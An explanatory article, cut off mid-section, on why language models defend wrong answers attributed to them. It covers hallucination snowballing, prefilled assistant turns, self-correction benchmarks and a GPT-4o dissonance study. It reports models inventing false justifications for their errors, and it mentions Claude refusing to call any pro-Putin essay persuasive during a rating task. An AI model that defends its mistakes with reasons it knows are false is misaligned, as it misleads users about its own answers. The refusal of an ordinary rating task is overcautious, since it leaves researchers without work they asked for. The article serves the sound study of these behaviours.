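# Why language models defend answers attributed to them

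## What it means for a model to have an earlier answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. When a user asks about a mistake the model has made, the model often defends it. Some of the reasons it gives are also false, and the same model may well label them false if a user asks about them in a fresh conversation. Researchers call this pattern hallucination snowballing. Models also defend wrong answers that someone else has written into their side of the conversation.

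People also stand by what they have said, sometimes even when it is unreasonable, and psychologists attribute part of this to a drive to keep one's beliefs consistent with one's past behavior. Applying that explanation to language models requires a fairly exact idea of what "the model's earlier answer" is, because it is less than a person's memory of having said something.

### One token at a time

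A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If the tokens of a text are x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the model gives the whole text the probability

p(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ᵢ means the product of the terms for every i from 1 to n. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. To write a reply, the program works through the same terms in order. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Conditioning means computing the next token from all the text already there.

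Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is a prime number. It looks like one, but 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose also that the model gives "No" a 70% probability of being the first token of its reply and "Yes" 30%. In about three runs out of ten it writes "Yes", which then stays in the input for every later token. The model can still write "Actually, that is wrong" a few words later, but only as the continuation of a text that already contains "Yes". The question is still in the input too, so the model can work out again whatever it can about 91, but the transcript doesn't show that "No" was the likelier answer.

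The formula doesn't explain why the next words should defend the "Yes". It is the chain rule of probability theory, and it holds for any probability distribution over texts, including one that describes the speech of a person who corrects every slip at once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, from a purely statistical perspective, the autocomplete view of a language model is no more significant than the fact that a human speaker produces one word at a time, though they are explaining why models make errors, not why models defend them. Knowing that a model only predicts the next token therefore tells us very little about whether it will defend an answer. That depends on the particular values of the conditional probabilities, which come from training, first on a very large body of text and then in further rounds that turn a predictor of text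 into an assistant.

The same paper defines hallucination, the usual word for these errors, as a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. Some researchers use the word for any output without grounding in the training data or the prompt, but the narrower sense is the useful one here. In one test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The paper attributes such guesses to the statistics of training and to benchmarks that award a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". Because its answers differed, the model does not seem to hold a settled, mistaken belief about the birthday. Yet whichever date it gives becomes part of the conversation, and its next reply has to start from a transcript that contains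 that date and none of the others.

### A conversation is one transcript

In a chat, the model's input is a single text, though the chat looks like an exchange between two parties who each remember it. The chat software joins all the messages and inserts role markers, special tokens that show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. An assistant turn is a part that these markers label as the model's writing. Anthropic says that it trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns, and that a developer supplies the prior turns and the model generates the next one.

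The model itself keeps nothing between replies. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" and tells developers who manage a conversation themselves to send the model's previous output back as input. Anthropic likewise has developers send the full history with every request by default. OpenAI also offers a service that stores the conversation for the developer, but the earlier tokens still count and are billed as input with each request. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this running text to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same from one turn to the next. Software often saves its intermediate computations on earlier tokens for reuse, but these follow from the tokens, so they give the model no memory beyond the text.

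In most cases, then, a model's earlier answer is text in an assistant turn, and it does not carry over to a new conversation.

The main exception is hidden reasoning. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users see only a summary of it or nothing. If the software removes this reasoning before the next turn, the model's input contains its answer but not the reasoning behind it. Any explanation the model then gives of how it reached the answer is a reconstruction.

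Removing the reasoning from earlier turns used to be the normal practice, and it still is for older models but not for the newest ones. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Opus models from Opus 4.5 on, Sonnet models from Sonnet 4.6 on, the Fable and Mythos models, and Haiku 5.5 keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Anthropic's software strips it for earlier Opus and Sonnet models and for Haiku models up to Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also receive reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its models from before that release do not. For gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends dropping the earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer.

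Even where reasoning is retained by default, developers can switch retention off, and changing models mid-conversation can lose the reasoning. Anthropic notes, for example, that a user who moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses the reasoning from earlier turns. Within a single turn, however, a model that calls a tool, for instance to look up the weather, receives its reasoning back along with the tool's result. This is true of both older and newer models.

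This affects how to interpret experiments. When an older reasoning model defends its answer from the previous turn, its input usually contains that answer but not the reasoning behind it. A newer model may also have the reasoning in its input, so if it gives the same reasons again, it may only be repeating them from there.

### The same wrong answer from three sources

Since an earlier answer is a stretch of text in a certain place, somebody other than the model can put it there. Text of this kind is a prefill. In its older documentation, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the company recommended the technique to developers as a way of fixing the format of a reply or holding the model to a role: the developer writes the opening of the assistant turn, and Claude carries on from where it stops. Anthropic illustrated it with a question about Claude's favourite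 colour. The developer's opening says that an AI has no favourite, but that if it had to pick, "it would be green because", and there the prefill ends. Somebody else has made the choice, and the model's task is to supply the reason. (Psychologists know a human counterpart, choice blindness, in which people explain a choice that they did not make.)

Researchers also use two terms from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule a system uses to pick its outputs. Text the model generated is on-policy, and text in its transcript from any other source, including a prefill, is off-policy.

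Anthropic has since closed one of the two routes. It says that Claude models from version 4.6 on return an error if the transcript ends in an unfinished assistant turn for the model to complete. Developers can still use the other route, which is to write a whole past answer, add a new question from the user, and let the model reply. Anthropic tells them that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude".

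The number 91 will do as an example. A user asks whether 91 is prime, the answer in the transcript reads "Yes, 91 is prime.", and the user then writes "Can you explain that?" The wrong answer can get into the transcript in any of these ways:

| Case | Who wrote "Yes, 91 is prime." | Where the sentence stands |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Generated | The model, in its previous reply | Assistant turn |
| (b) Prefilled | An experimenter | Assistant turn |
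| (c) Quoted | The user, who reports what a friend said | User's turn |

If a model receives no earlier reasoning, (a) and (b) produce the same input, token for token. The model therefore computes the same probabilities for its next words, and nothing in its input shows who wrote the sentence. In practice, a prefill often differs from what the model would have written. It may be in another style, or give an answer that the model would give once in a thousand tries, and a model could in principle detect that improbability.

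The comparison is more complicated for models that keep their reasoning. In case (a), a block of reasoning may precede the answer. In case (b), an experimenter cannot forge such a block, at least with Claude, because Anthropic attaches an encrypted signature to each block and checks that Claude generated it. But a missing block doesn't prove that the answer was planted, since recent Claude models skip the reasoning on some simple questions.

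In (a), the model picked the answer itself. Whatever led it to write that 91 is prime, such as a half-learned fact or a bad rule of thumb about odd numbers, is still at work when it explains, so its defence may only show that it makes the same mistake twice. The prefill in (b) avoids this problem because the experimenter can plant a wrong answer to a question that the model nearly always gets right. If the model defends that answer, the original error cannot be the cause. Case (c) keeps the words the same but attributes them to someone else, so a gap between (b) and (c) shows how much it matters that the transcript marks the answer as the model's own.

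### What psychologists mean by a consistency motive

The best-known account of the human tendency is the theory of cognitive dissonance, from the social psychologist Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Two things that a person knows or believes are dissonant when the opposite of one would follow from the other, as with "I smoke" and "smoking will kill me". Dissonance is uncomfortable, and the discomfort drives people to reduce it. They can change one of the two elements, add new ones that lessen the conflict, or persuade themselves that the matter is unimportant. Past conduct is hard to change, so people often change the belief instead. A consistency motive in this sense differs from a habit of repeating oneself because it has an emotional cause and can alter what the person thinks.

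Festinger and James Carlsmith published the classic experiment in 1959, under the title *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. Each student spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, filling and emptying a tray of spools and then repeatedly giving wooden pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, actually a confederate, that the work had been enjoyable. Later an interviewer asked every student how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Festinger's interpretation was that $20 was reason enough to lie and $1 was not, so the students paid $1 could not justify what they had said and eased their discomfort by coming to like the tasks. Each group had only 20 students, and the discomfort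 was inferred from the ratings, not measured. But the direction of the result is striking, because a simple theory of reward would predict a larger change in the better-paid students.

### Motive or conditioning

The student who was paid $1 kept the changed opinion after moving to another room and meeting a different interviewer. For a model, the equivalent of leaving the room is starting a new conversation, which doesn't contain the earlier answer. So whatever makes a model stick to its answer has to act through the transcript.

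If a model had something like a consistency motive, it would still show up as next-token probabilities that depend on the text so far, so pointing out that models condition on their input doesn't refute the idea. The question is whether commitment to an earlier answer works like the human motive, where the answer has a special pull because it is one's own, or follows from conditioning alone, so that any text in the same position would have a similar pull. Researchers have offered three explanations.

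One explanation is that the model only continues the text in front of it, and defends the answer because writers in its training data far more often support a claim than withdraw it right after making it.

The second is that training has given models something that works like the human need to be consistent, which pushes them to defend an answer because it is theirs.

The third is that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence, since whoever wrote it probably had reasons for it. Similarly, self-perception theory holds that people infer their own attitudes from their behavior.

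## First view: the model only continues the text in front of it

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 said no, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

The paper introduced the term "hallucination snowballing" and proposed a simple explanation for the behavior. Training teaches a model to continue text in a way that fits what came before, and a factor fits after "9677 is not prime."

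### What usually comes after "not prime"

People who write that a number is not prime have usually learned this by finding a factor, so they give the factor next. They seldom write "sorry, it is prime after all", and if they do wrongly say that a number is not prime, they tend to fix it before anyone else reads the text. In the version of their paper published at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is why models defend their earlier mistakes. Models learn mostly from finished drafts, which contain few examples of a writer going back on an earlier sentence.

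Suppose that a model has just written "No, 9677 is not prime." Here are some invented probabilities for what it writes next:

| Continuation | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| A factor ("It is equal to 13 × …") | 0.90 |
| Another supporting remark, or the end of the reply | 0.08 |
| A retraction ("Sorry, it is prime") | 0.02 |

Since 9677 is prime, any factor the model names besides 1 and 9677 will be wrong. With these numbers, nine replies in ten contain a false claim, even though the model has no bias toward false claims.

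Suppose that the same model, asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, gives "No" a probability of 0.95. The two figures don't conflict, because this one is the probability of an answer to a bare question about 13, while the other is the probability of a factor after a sentence that implies there is one. The model can still write a factor even if it takes into account evidence that 9677 is prime. Suppose its processing of the digits yields enough evidence to multiply the odds of a retraction by ten. The odds rise from 2 : 98 to 20 : 98, which is a probability of about 17%, so a program that always picks the most likely continuation still writes a factor.

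This is the view at its strongest. It explains how a model can make a claim that it rejects elsewhere, without assuming any motive or memory.

### Three sets of 500 questions

Zhang and colleagues wanted questions on which a wrong answer would call for a specific false claim, so that they could extract the claim and check it. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- *Primes.* Is this number, a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, a prime number? The right answer is always yes, and a wrong "No" calls for a factorization.
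- *Senators.* Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The right answer is always no, and a wrong "Yes" calls for a name.
- *Flights.* The question lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether some series of them leads from one city to another. The right answer is always no, and a wrong "Yes" calls for a route with at least one invalid connection.

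GPT-4 and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) answered these questions while set to pick the most likely token at every step. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.87%. Whenever either model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer.

The researchers then took the false claim out of each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 had said that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, went to the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately where Hale went to college, it answered Bowdoin College. They counted a claim as a snowballed hallucination only if the model rejected it in the new session.

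| Questions | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: supporting claims it later rejected | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: supporting claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 374 | 346 | 339 | 125 |
| Senators | 435 | 323 | 153 | 98 |
| Flights | 442 | 417 | 410 | 396 |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own supporting claims and ChatGPT 67.37%. (ChatGPT's average should probably be 65.8%, because the paper gives 68.6% for the senators, but 98 out of 153 is 64.1%.) ChatGPT's rate varied widely between the sets. It rejected nearly all of its invalid flights but confirmed most of its false factors.

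The accuracy figures look worse than they are. Every question in a set has the same right answer, so the score depends heavily on whether a model tends to answer "Yes" or "No". A program that always answered "No" would score 0% on the primes and 100% on the other two sets.

### Why the first word is so often wrong

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, computes each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. But finding a route through a list of flights takes several steps in sequence, because each flight has to leave from where the last one landed, and checking by hand whether 9677 is prime means trying the 25 primes up to 97. If the reply starts with "Yes" or "No", the model has to do all the work in a single pass.

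Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. In a single step, a transformer whose internal numbers have limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. Neither route-finding nor primality testing is in that class if some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true.

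The theorem gives a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't prove that these particular questions cause them. It applies to inputs that can grow without limit, whereas there are fewer than 2,300 primes below 20,000, and a large model could in principle memorize them. It also doesn't cover the senator questions, which are hard because the model has to search through remembered facts. And a model could always say that it isn't sure, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing.

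If lack of computation is the cause, extra steps should help, because each token that a model writes goes back into its input and gives it another pass through the layers. So Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, which leads the model to write its reasoning before its answer. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.40% to 3.87%, and ChatGPT's from 60.13% to 9.40%. The number of false claims that GPT-4 made and later rejected fell from 1,086 to 55.

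The errors that remained still snowballed. GPT-4 rejected 55 of the 58 false claims behind them. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and its next step relied on the nonexistent flight. Zhang and colleagues later tried composite questions, such as whether any of three given numbers is not prime. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, and over 65% of the errors snowballed. Llama 2 70B, an openly released model from Meta, was wrong about 67% of the time on average, with or without the prompt.

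Increasing the temperature, which makes output more random by spreading probability away from the most likely token, didn't help much either. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 0.9, GPT-4's error rate went from 83.40% to 81.67% and ChatGPT's from 60.13% to 58.53%, and the share of rejected claims hardly changed.

The 2024 paper also reports a test of beam search on Llama 2. This method keeps several candidate texts (here, ten) and compares their total probabilities, so a bad opening can lose to a better one if the explanation that follows it is improbable. Llama 2's average error rate stayed at 66.67%. This is some evidence for the continuation view, because it suggests that the model gives a high probability to the whole reply, including the false explanation, and not just to a wrong first word.

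### What the recognition test establishes

The recognition test shows that many of the false claims don't come from a simple gap in knowledge. The flights are the best evidence, because the model has the full list in front of it both times. It writes "Yes" and uses a flight from K to G, but when asked about that flight, it answers that there isn't one.

The primes are weaker evidence, because a model that tends to answer "No" to questions about large numbers could appear to recognize its mistake without doing so. It would say that the prime is not prime, and then say that the factor it had given does not divide the number, which is correct for any factor a model would plausibly offer. When Zhang and colleagues ran the tests again in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong and rejected the factors in 478 of those cases, which is close to what a program that always says "No" would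 do. This objection doesn't apply to the flights or the senators, where the model has to say "Yes" to make the mistake and then "No" to reject it.

The test doesn't show why the model gave the false factor. A model with a drive to be consistent would give it, and so would a model that took "not prime" as evidence about the number. Besides the earlier answer, the two sessions also differ in task, since the model names a factor in one and checks it in the other, and checking is easier. To isolate the effect of the earlier answer, an experimenter would have to ask the model to check the factor while "9677 is not prime" is still in the conversation.

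Zhang and colleagues mention a parallel that favours the continuation view. Models also make things up when a user asks a question with a false premise, such as "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" The false premise comes from the user, so the model has no answer of its own to defend.

### Newer models

In the March 2024 run, GPT-4 was wrong on 75.90% of the questions and rejected 93.40% of its supporting claims. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 88.60% and 90.70%, both higher than a year earlier. The effect therefore persisted after a year of updates, though the run tested the same two model families.

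*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark for hallucinations, gave the three sets to 14 models. GPT-4 was wrong on 86% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 83% and Llama 3 70B on 87%. RedPajama 3B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest error rate, 39%, which again suggests that the score measures a lean towards "Yes" or "No" more than it measures skill. HALoGEN repeats only part of the original experiment. Its prompt tells the model to answer yes or no first, so the early commitment comes from the instructions, and it doesn't include the recognition test. Its models date from 2023 and 2024.

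Nobody seems to have published results for the three question sets, with the recognition test, on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the original effect in current models is unknown. It is probably much smaller on these exact questions, at least for models that write a chain of thought before they answer, because "Yes" or "No" is no longer the first token they produce. But some recent models skip the reasoning when a question looks simple, as "Is 9677 prime?" does.

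*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) also provides indirect evidence. Tsui planted errors in the assistant turn, from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in longer solutions to mathematics problems, and let models continue from there. Models without a reasoning mode often left the error uncorrected, while reasoning models mostly recovered. Tsui attributes the difference to training text, as the continuation view would predict. He counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on" in the datasets that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The median example contains none of these words in the ordinary datasets, compared with 30 and 170 in two large datasets of reasoning text.

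He also tried adding the word "Wait" after the planted error. DeepSeek-V3, a model without a reasoning mode, then reached a correct final answer in 90% of cases, up from 57% and about the same as its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, at 91%. The result fits the invented table well. The model can produce the correction but gives a low probability to the word that would start it, and once someone supplies that word, the model usually makes the correction.

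In longer texts, errors still seem to lead to more errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) had openly released models write long factual answers and checked each claim against the web. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one, by a factor that rose with size from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The bigger models still made fewer errors overall, and their rate of false claims after a true one fell from 74% to 29% over the same range.

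A false claim may also follow another because the model knows little about the topic. Chakrabarti partly controls for this by looking only at answers that contain both true and false claims, but a model can know some parts of a person's life better than others. In another experiment, he used a stronger model as a reference to adjust the model's token probabilities between a false claim and the next claim, which prevented 21–60% of the false claims that would have followed. This makes a causal link more likely, although the adjustment may also have passed on some of the stronger model's knowledge. The study shows that errors compound, but it did not test whether the model could recognize the later ones as false.

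### The model as a player of characters

In the argument about "not prime", the earlier answer is just a string of words that certain other words usually follow. A richer version of the view starts from the fact that texts have authors, and that a good predictor has to consider who seems to be writing.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, others believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has one author, whose type is not stated. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long, and then had it write new ones. As a group, the new articles contradicted each other, as the encyclopedia's did. But 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author, and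 the other 36% fitted only an author who believes both sets. A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A articles, 89% of the statements it produced were A statements.

So the model had learned to infer an author from the first few statements and continue as that author would, though nobody had trained it on author labels. Andreas argues that the same happens on a larger scale with text from the internet. If a model writes "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", a plausible continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would believe. The belief belongs to this hypothetical author rather than to the model as a whole.

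Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chat systems. They compare a dialogue agent to an improvising actor, who works out the character while performing without a script. At the start of a conversation many characters are possible, and the model in effect maintains a distribution over those that fit the text so far. Each token the program picks narrows the distribution. If a user goes back to an earlier point and takes another branch, the character may turn out differently.

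On this view, the words "No, 9677 is not prime" narrow the possible characters to people who would say this, most of whom know a factor. The model then writes what such a person would write next. It can imitate the confidence and form of their explanation, but it can't give a true factor because 9677 is prime.

Role-play explains why defences often come with a matching tone and further details that fit the error, which the simpler argument does not. But it is also more flexible, which is a weakness. A character who has said something false might be a stubborn expert, or a polite assistant who apologizes as soon as anyone expresses doubt. The model's training determines which one it plays, so role-play is compatible with both defence and retraction. Andreas is also cautious about applying the toy result to real language models. He opens with a sample from a GPT-3 model that contradicts itself,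 which a model that reliably stayed in character would not do. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that they ate it as a child because she always made it.

### What "only" has to exclude

In every version of this view, the model only continues the text. Taken literally, this rules out no explanation, since even a motive to stay consistent would show up as a conditional probability. The next section takes up an objection of this kind, which Cummins and colleagues put in terms of the model's context window. It also remains open why an answer has the effect it does. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several methods that improve self-correction and notes that none of them formally explains why generating a token should suppress the ability to detect its error.

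This view is informative only if it specifies which features of the text matter. Here, q is the question, a is the earlier answer, and s is the speaker label, which comes from the role markers in the transcript. The view can be stated as a narrow claim or a wide claim.

**The narrow claim** is that only the content of the earlier answer matters:

P(defence | q, a, s = assistant) = P(defence | q, a, s = user)

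If the model only continues the text in front of it, it should follow "9677 is not prime" with a factor no matter who said it. It should defend the sentence just as often when an experimenter moves it from the assistant turn to the user's message, or tells the model that someone else wrote it. The lightbulb question fits this view.

**The wide claim** is that the speaker label matters too, because it is part of the text. In the conversations models learn from, assistants explain their own statements and correct users' mistakes. So the two probabilities can differ without anything like a motive, and on the wide claim they probably do.

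Neither claim predicts a difference between a generated answer and a prefill when the two inputs are identical. The claims can be separated by comparing the assistant's turn with the user's. Tsui ran a version of this comparison on 14 openly released models without a reasoning mode, placing the same error in one turn or the other. On average, a model corrected about 36 errors in its own turn for every 100 it corrected in the user's message. This result is hard to reconcile with the narrow claim.

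Tsui's experiment doesn't quite test whether models defend their errors. A model that finds an error in the user's message has to start a new reply, whereas a model with an error in its own turn can stop writing, as one did after "The answer is 3." Tsui counts that as a failure to correct, but the model hasn't defended anything. He also points out that his design changes the speaker label and the position of the text together, so he limits his conclusion to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. When he took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Models may therefore miss most real errors even when the speaker changes, perhaps because they lack the knowledge to spot them.

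The wide claim fits Tsui's result, but it would have fitted the opposite result nearly as well, because one could have said that assistants tend to correct themselves. The claim is testable only if we specify where the label's effect comes from. If it comes from the statistics of training text, the effect should shrink when that text contains more self-correction. Tsui reports such a change after a small amount of extra training, and a later section covers that result.

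If the model only continues the text in front of it, it should treat the assistant like any other speaker whose lines it writes. Suppose it is writing a play in which a character called Anna wrongly says that 9677 is not prime. Anna's next line should defend that answer about as often as an assistant would, apart from differences in how assistants and characters in plays usually talk. If the model defended the assistant's errors much more often than Anna's even after allowing for those differences, the statistics of speakers would not explain the gap.

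## Second view: models have something like a need to be consistent

According to the second view, if a model did defend the assistant's errors more stubbornly than Anna's, it would do so because it treats the assistant's errors as its own and training has given it something like the human need to be consistent.

The main evidence comes from *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025), in which psychologists had OpenAI's GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the position it had argued, and moved further when the prompt presented the essay as the model's free choice. The psychologists conclude that GPT-4o has the beginnings of a humanlike drive towards consistency, along with a "functional analog" of the human sense of self.

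A functional analogue of a human drive does the same job as the drive, whatever it is made of and whether or not it involves feeling. Lehr and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not show consciousness or free will, and they describe the effect as a kind of mimicry. They also argue that a model could acquire human drives without having faced the pressures of evolution. If human language reflects a tendency, a system that learns to predict human language may pick up that tendency, even if nobody knew it was there.

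### What would count as a motive

A motive in a language model would have to be a pattern in its next-token probabilities. Psychology suggests three features that would distinguish a motive to be consistent from a habit of supporting whatever came before.

A motive has a goal, and there can be several ways to reach it. In Festinger's theory, people who can't reduce dissonance in one way can do it in another. Suppose a model has answered "Yes" when asked whether 91 is prime, and the user points out that 7 × 13 = 91. Most text would continue with an admission of error, so a model that merely continues text should usually admit the mistake. A model with a motive to be consistent would look for another way to defend the "Yes". It might claim that it had misread the question as being about 97, or that it was using "prime" loosely.

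A need to be consistent should also make answers less accurate, though only to a limited extent. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) argues that people who want to reach a conclusion can't simply adopt it. They search their memory for facts and rules that favour it, and reach it only if they can build a justification that would look reasonable to an outsider. A motive of this kind should therefore distort answers most where the evidence is mixed and least where it is overwhelming.

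According to Fiery Cushman's *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), a person acts out of habit, instinct or social pressure, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then often adopts them. Cushman thinks this is useful on the whole, because habits and norms contain information that a person's reasoning would otherwise miss. If a language model rationalizes in this way, the reasons it invents should affect its later answers. For example, a model that defends "91 is prime" by claiming that 91 has no factor below 10 would go on to use that claim when it answers other questions about 91.

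The last feature is that the tendency gets stronger when the self is involved. People should defend a statement more strongly if they made it themselves, and more strongly still if they made it freely. Lehr and colleagues built their experiment around this feature.

### Essays about Putin

Their method comes from research on induced compliance, the procedure behind Festinger and Carlsmith's peg-turning experiment. An experimenter gets people to say or do something that goes against their views, then measures whether those views have changed. In many later versions, participants write an essay.

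For Study 1, the researchers opened 150 conversations in the ChatGPT web interface in October 2024, with the memory feature off. In 50 of them, the prompt said a future study needed essays of about 600 words that cast Putin as either a good or a bad leader. It told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which to write, but that the researchers already had a few anti-Putin essays and needed more pro-Putin ones. In another 50, the prompt said they had a few pro-Putin essays and needed more anti-Putin ones. The last 50, the control group, asked for an essay on the normal distribution, or bell curve.

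In the next message, the researchers introduced what they said was an unrelated task. They told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay and asked for its "true perceptions". Without these instructions, the model might have guessed that the researchers liked Putin and agreed with them to please them. GPT-4o then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic policies and vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence another. They had noticed that GPT-4o's ratings drifted between days and between accounts, so they ran the three kinds of conversation in matched sets.

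They combined the four ratings into a single score, where 0 is the average across all conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The average score was 1.04 after a pro-Putin essay, 0.00 after the essay on statistics, and −1.03 after an anti-Putin essay. The gap between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays gives a Cohen's d of 3.78. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

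Lehr and colleagues point out that effects of this size don't occur in research on people. That comparison is a bit unfair, because the spread within a human group includes real differences of opinion, while the spread between repeated runs of one model comes mostly from the random choice of tokens. In their first pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 5.14 on average after writing a freely chosen pro-Putin essay and 2.10 after an anti-Putin one. This gap gives a d of 7.9 only because the spread within each group was less than half a point. If the spread were one and a half points, as it might well be among people, the same gap would give a d of 2.

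The raw shifts are still considerable. According to Harvard's article about the study, *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. In the pilot, where the prompts lacked the instruction to disregard the essay, the gap on leadership was three points. So the instruction probably weakened the effect without removing it, although the pilot differed in other ways too.

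The parallel with human dissonance is looser than it seems. People in dissonance experiments argue against something they believe, but GPT-4o had no firm attitude for either essay to contradict. In the first pilot's control groups, it rated Putin's leadership 3.98 and 3.97, almost exactly "neither good nor bad".

### A free choice or an order

Lehr and colleagues agree that Study 1 can be explained without a motive. Praise of Putin in the input makes more praise likelier in the output. They call this a context window effect, where the context window is all the text a model can take in at once.

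Study 2 was meant to rule this out as the full explanation. It had 900 conversations in six groups of 150. Half used the "freely choose" wording of Study 1. In the other half, the prompt was an order that GPT-4o "must write" a pro-Putin essay, an anti-Putin essay, or one on the normal distribution, and it ended with a sentence beginning "I insist". The rest of the conversation was the same in both halves.

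If the ratings move only because the transcript contains favourable or unfavourable text about Putin, the wording of the request shouldn't matter. According to dissonance theory, it matters a lot in people. Someone who writes an essay under orders has a sufficient reason for having done it, like the student who got $20, but someone who thinks they chose to write it has to reconcile the essay with what they believe. Before their first pilots, the researchers expected choice to make no difference to GPT-4o.

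It did make a difference. The ratings are on the same kind of scale as in Study 1, and d compares each group with its control:

| Essay | Under orders: rating | Under orders: d | Free choice: rating | Free choice: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin | 0.85 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | | 0.01 | |
| Anti-Putin | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |
| Gap between pro and anti | 1.76 | 3.23 | 2.32 | 4.18 |

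Free choice raised the ratings after pro-Putin essays by d = 0.98 and lowered them after anti-Putin essays by d = 0.25. The second difference is less secure, because it was significant when the researchers scored GPT-4o's written answers but not when they used only the numbers it gave. The words and numbers sometimes didn't match. For example, GPT-4o might call Putin a "slightly to somewhat bad" leader, which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. Lehr and colleagues argue that the effect only looks lopsided because free choice also raised the ratings a little in the control group. The data support them, since measured against the controls, free choice increased the pro-Putin shift by 0.29 and the anti-Putin shift by 0.27.

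In the table, the gap between pro and anti is 1.76 even when GPT-4o has no choice, about three quarters of the gap under free choice. Lehr and colleagues note that such a large gap without choice is unusual for people, at least according to the classic studies, and accept that part of GPT-4o's shift may be a plain context effect. They attribute the remaining quarter of the free-choice gap to something like a self.

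### Better essays or a stronger pull

GPT-4o might have written more convincing essays when it was free to choose and then been more swayed by them. To check, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays. It rated how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear the writing was, and how satisfying the argument would be to a reader who already agreed. The researchers had planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to call a pro-Putin essay persuasive.

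Freely chosen pro-Putin essays were slightly more positive than those written under orders, scoring 6.41 out of 7 against 6.28. But when the researchers adjusted for all four ratings, the extra gap that choice produced fell only from 0.56 to 0.53.

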